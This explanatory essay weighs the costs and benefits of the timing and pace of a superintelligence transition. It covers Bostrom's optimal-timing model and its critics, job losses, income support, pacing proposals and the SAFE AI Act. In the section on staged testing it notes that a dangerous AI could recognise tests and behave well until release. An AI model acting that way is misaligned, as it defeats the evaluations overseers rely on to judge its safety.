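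Longer lives have the opposite effect, and a much larger one. Suppose everyone who survives the transition gains another 40 years at a quality of 2. The break-even risk rises to 73% for the person with 40 years left and to 85% for the person with 15. Older people therefore have more reason than younger people to accept the risk of a transition if it extends their lives and the new medicine arrives in time, although they have more reason to fear a transition without life extension.

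### Bostrom's case for an early launch

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues that people alive today could gain from launching superintelligence even if the risk of extinction is high. He compares this to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would lead to medicine that keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. At about 0.07% a year, this gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching now is then better than never launching if

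(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below 97%. Nearly all of this result comes from the 1,400 years. If the new medicine added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%, or 67% if life after the launch were also twice as good.

Waiting is a third option, because safety research could lower the risk. In Bostrom's basic timing model, m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, m₁ is the rate after a successful one, and r is the rate at which the risk of catastrophe falls. The best time to launch is when that risk has dropped to

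(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

With m₀ at 2.5% and the risk falling by a tenth each year, this threshold is about 19%. At that level, another year of research would remove about 2 percentage points of risk, but 2.5% of people would die during the year. About four-fifths of them would have survived the launch, so the two effects cancel out.

The table applies the formula to different rates of progress.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% | Wait if risk starts at 80% |
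|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Very slow progress makes waiting pointless unless the risk is extreme, while very fast progress soon makes it unnecessary.

These waits are probably too short, because the model overstates early deaths. Bostrom writes that 170,000 people die every day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the world's population. The model uses 2.5% because it spreads deaths evenly over time, although most people alive today will die decades from now. At 0.8%, the threshold in the example falls from 19% to about 6%, though it would rise as today's population aged. If the risk were 15%, this correction would change the model's result from launching immediately to waiting.

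According to Bostrom, caring less about the distant future delays the best launch date if life only becomes longer, but can bring it forward if life also becomes much better. Risk aversion delays it moderately.

The best timing also depends on when safety research is most productive. Bostrom expects rapid safety progress just after AGI becomes possible, because researchers could then study the actual system and use its help. This leads to the paper's motto, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly towards AGI, then pausing for months or a few years before deploying it fully. Bostrom says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

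### Objections to the calculation

The paper takes a person-affecting view, so it doesn't count the people who would never be born because of an extinction. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström finds this especially troubling from someone whose earlier work stressed the enormous number of people who could live in the future. Häggström also points out that, with some settings, an immediate launch is the best choice in the model even at a 95% risk of catastrophe.

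Other critics argue that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* misrepresents the interests of people already alive. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, objects to combining a person-affecting view with such a narrow measure of welfare. Existing people may want their children to be happy, want the world to continue, or want to live in a world they understand. In the surgery comparison, a planner decides when to operate without asking what the patient wants.

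Bostrom replies that the paper works out the implications of one moral view and doesn't endorse it as the whole truth. The paper considers people's concern for their relatives, but treats the effects as roughly cancelling out because old and young people care about each other. That doesn't answer the objection, since extinction would kill both. If people alive today care whether humanity survives them, a calculation made on their behalf has to include that preference.

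Some commenters worry about outcomes worse than death. If a few powerful people controlled superintelligence, everyone else might live in permanent servitude. One reply is that nobody would need human servants once machines did everything better, but a ruler might still enjoy dominating people. If servitude were as bad as a good life is good, and lasted as long, a 1% risk of it would count as much as a 2% risk of death.

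Häggström also proposes that at least a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone takes the gamble. People with little to lose could reasonably vote differently from people with comfortable lives.

### Who gains from speed

Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier AI launch, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. Giving extra weight to the worst-off would therefore favour a faster transition.

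This depends on superintelligence extending lives. In the example without longer lives, if the transition has a 20% risk of death and a 10-year loss period, someone with 70 years left would gain from a five-year delay that cut the risk to below about 17%. Someone with 40 years left would need a cut to below about 15%. Someone with 15 years left would do best if the transition never happened, and no cut in risk would be enough to justify the delay for them, because the delay would use up all the good years they would get from the transition.

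The speed of a transition also affects how many people lose their jobs. Suppose careers last 40 years and workers' ages are evenly spread. If an occupation has to shrink by half over 20 years, employers can shrink it by not replacing people who retire. If it has to shrink by half in five years, only an eighth of the workers will have retired, so another three-eighths must lose their jobs.

A slower transition would protect mid-career workers, but young people would still find fewer openings. Young people need training for other work, while older workers who lose their jobs are more likely to need an income until they can draw a pension. Slowing automation helps wages most if investment continues, and slowing investment too would mostly postpone the problem.

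### Medicine before lost wages

The order of events matters most to people with little time left. Someone with 8 years left would spend all of them in a 10-year loss period at a quality of 0.8, for a total of 6.4 quality-adjusted years instead of 8. If a new treatment first gave them another 10 years, they would live through the loss period and then have 8 years at a quality of 2, for a total of 24.

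Early medical gains would also make it less risky to wait for AGI. Bostrom imagines that, within five years, medicine cuts the rate of age-related decline by 90% without superintelligence. Waiting 50 years would then carry about as much risk of death as 9.5 years does now, because people would face five years at the present rate and 45 at a tenth of it. Most people alive today could wait for a much safer system and still benefit from it.

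A commenter on LessWrong criticises the paper for treating better longevity medicine as a side case without estimating how likely it is. Bostrom agrees that such medicine would justify waiting longer, but notes that progress so far has been slow. New treatments also have to pass clinical trials and then reach people around the world.

Governments could pay for more trials and make successful treatments cheap, much as vaccination helped poor families in industrial Britain before their wages rose. Where health insurance comes with a job, governments would also need to keep people insured when they lose their work, or the people who lost wages first could miss the medical gains too.

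### Paying people during the loss period

Income support can make the loss period less harmful, though it can't shorten it. If payments in the first example raise the quality of those years from 0.8 to 1, the break-even risk for someone with 40 years left and a 30-year loss period rises from 9% to 20%. With those payments and no risk of death, nobody loses, however long the loss period lasts.

Korinek and Suh's wage model, in which someone who owns no capital earns 1.40 at the start, can be used to roughly estimate the cost. The table shows what share of all income from capital would have to be paid out equally to everyone to bring that person's income back to 1.40.

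| Stage | Wage | Capital income per person | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines do 70% of tasks, capital unchanged | 1.17 | 1.37 | 17% |
| Machines do 80% of tasks, capital unchanged | 0.62 | 2.17 | 36% |
| Machines do 90% of tasks, capital unchanged | 0.50 | 2.30 | 39% |
| Machines do all tasks, capital doubled | 0.50 | 4.60 | 20% |

People need support most before capital has had time to grow, so a programme designed for the rich economy at the end of the transition could be too small at that stage.

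Governments could raise the money by taxing profits or by owning part of the capital. A public fund that owned a fifth of the capital could make the payments in the last row from its income. The fund would do better to buy its shares early, because their price rises once investors expect large profits, but it could lose money if those profits never came.

Giving shares directly to households would spread ownership further. People might then find their income easier to defend than a benefit that politicians set each year. But some would sell their shares cheaply when they needed cash, so a rule against early sale might be needed. Existing owners would bear much of the cost of either policy, though they could still gain overall if output grew enough.

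People in countries without large AI companies are harder to protect. Their workers could face competition from AI, but their governments can't easily tax profits made abroad. A national fund could buy foreign shares, but poor countries have little money for this. Bostrom mentions that citizens of the leading country might benefit more than others, but sets the problem aside.

### Reversible steps and irreversible disasters

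AI could become as hard to give up as farming did if firms cut the jobs where beginners learn, or if hospitals and governments could no longer work without it.

Being able to return to the old arrangements is most valuable when nobody knows how long the losses will last. Suppose the losses are equally likely to last 10 years or more than 40. Someone with 40 years left would have a total of 68 in the good case and 32 in the bad one, compared with 40 under the old arrangements. If their society could go back after five bad years, the bad case would give 39. The average would rise from 50 to 53.5, and the possible loss would shrink from 8 to 1.

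Staged deployment can keep that option open. A government could allow an AI system in a few hospitals or regions first, keep trained staff available, and expand its use only if the results were good. The people in the trial would face the early errors, while everyone else would wait longer for the benefits. Compensating those harmed would make this fairer.

Nobody would be left to reverse a decision that caused extinction, so tests have to come before full deployment. In one version of Bostrom's model, developers don't know how risky their system is, and the chance that it fails each test equals its risk of causing a catastrophe. If a system is equally likely to have a risk of 5% or 50%, the average is 27.5%. If it passes three tests, the average falls to about 11%. If it fails the first, the average rises to about 46%. Developers who stuck to a fixed launch date would not be using this information.

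If a dangerous system can recognise the tests and behave well until its release, a series of passed tests would be much weaker evidence of safety than the calculation suggests. Häggström cites growing evidence that present systems are beginning to recognise when they are being tested.

### The case for pacing AI development

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which develops the AI system Claude, wants to slow AI progress without stopping it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a halt or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would miss great benefits. But he also argues that AI now advances so quickly that developers have to slow down enough to make it safe.

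Amodei proposes a law that would require risk assessments, outside tests and independent evaluators who work inside AI companies. After developing a much more capable model, a company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models. A government agency could extend the wait.

Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, estimates that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland, 2026). The effect is small because research continues in the meantime, though Lifland thinks his estimate slightly understates it.

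Waiting periods would do more if companies applied them to every improved model. Anthropic has adopted one of 14 days as an experiment.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

These estimates are medians with wide uncertainty, and those for the longer period assume it begins in January 2027. A few months would give a bookkeeper or programmer little extra time to change careers, so the main benefit for living people would have to come from lower risk.

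By Bostrom's figures, about 10 million people die every two months, or 0.13% of the world's population. If superintelligence could have saved them all, a two-month delay would save more lives than it lost, on average, if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than about 0.13 percentage points. A ten-year delay would have to reduce the risk by about 8 points, and probably more as the population aged. Someone who thinks the risk is 50% could easily accept a ten-year delay, but if the risk is 5%, even eliminating it would not justify waiting that long on these grounds alone.

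Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, so he favours pausing AI research as soon as possible and negotiating a slowdown with China. Under his plan, if China refused, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without falling behind. Amodei is more confident that careful developers can make the risk very small. Their disagreement about pace depends heavily on how hard they expect the safety research to be.

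Slowing down could also make matters worse. Bostrom lists many ways this could happen, including these:

- Development could move to less careful companies or countries, or into secret military programmes.
- Chips and algorithms could keep improving, so that AI advances in a sudden jump once the pause ends.
- A pause that came too early could seem pointless and make people less willing to accept a later one.
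- A temporary ban could become permanent, and enforcing it worldwide could require a dangerous concentration of power.

These are reasons to design a slowdown carefully, but they don't show that moving fast is safer. Bostrom also accepts that even a failed campaign for a pause could increase funding for safety research.

### What the SAFE AI Act would change

In November 2026, three members of the US Congress from both parties published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the act would require companies to have safety plans and report incidents, and would let states adopt stronger protections. A discussion draft followed.

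Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, consider this bill the strongest of three major proposals in Congress. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block models that seem unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The government's AI testing centre, CAISI, could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the resources companies use to develop frontier models.

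The FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards, while the rival MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE draft would go further than either by directly regulating the pace of AI development, including AI research that runs without meaningful human oversight.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed, although emergency powers to stop a model would begin almost immediately. Even if Congress had passed the act in December 2026, those measures would not apply until mid-2028.

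The draft's evaluators and limits could lower the risk of catastrophe, and its liability rules could help some people recover damages. Workers whose wages fell because AI did their jobs well would still need income support or a share of the profits.

### When rivals set the pace

A company can safely wait only while it is ahead. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei writes that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company acting alone could therefore pause for a few months, but not for the several years that are sometimes best in Bostrom's model.

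Suppose, with invented numbers, that two developers could each launch now with an 18% risk of catastrophe. If one waits and a less careful rival launches, the risk is 20%. If both wait, it falls to 5%. A developer who expects the other to launch can reduce the risk from 20% to 18% by launching first, and the other may reason the same way. Even if both want to reduce the risk, they could end up with an 18% risk when waiting together would have reduced it to 5%.

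Unlike the two groups in the farming example, each of these developers would prefer to wait if it could trust the other to do the same. But if being first brings enough money or power, a developer would launch even if its rival were waiting, and an agreement to wait would then need penalties as well as trust.

A mistake is more likely when there are more competitors. If five developers each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding their system is safe, there is a 41% chance that at least one will launch too early. Developers may also accept more risk than the public would. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* concludes that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to take bigger risks, so sharing safety techniques may not always reduce the overall risk.

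Amodei hopes that competition can also improve safety. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become more interested in the practice. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that this can help but argues that Anthropic's effort to stay ahead also pushes its rivals to go faster. A leading company also has a financial interest in the rules it supports. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) criticised a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October for being weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

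A national law could stop American companies from undercutting one another on safety, but it wouldn't bind companies in China. Bostrom suggests that if the two countries were equally advanced in AI, they could suspend large training runs for a limited time while inspectors checked that their biggest AI data centres were idle. Neither would then have to fall behind to gain time for safety work, though either could still cheat at a site the inspectors didn't know about.
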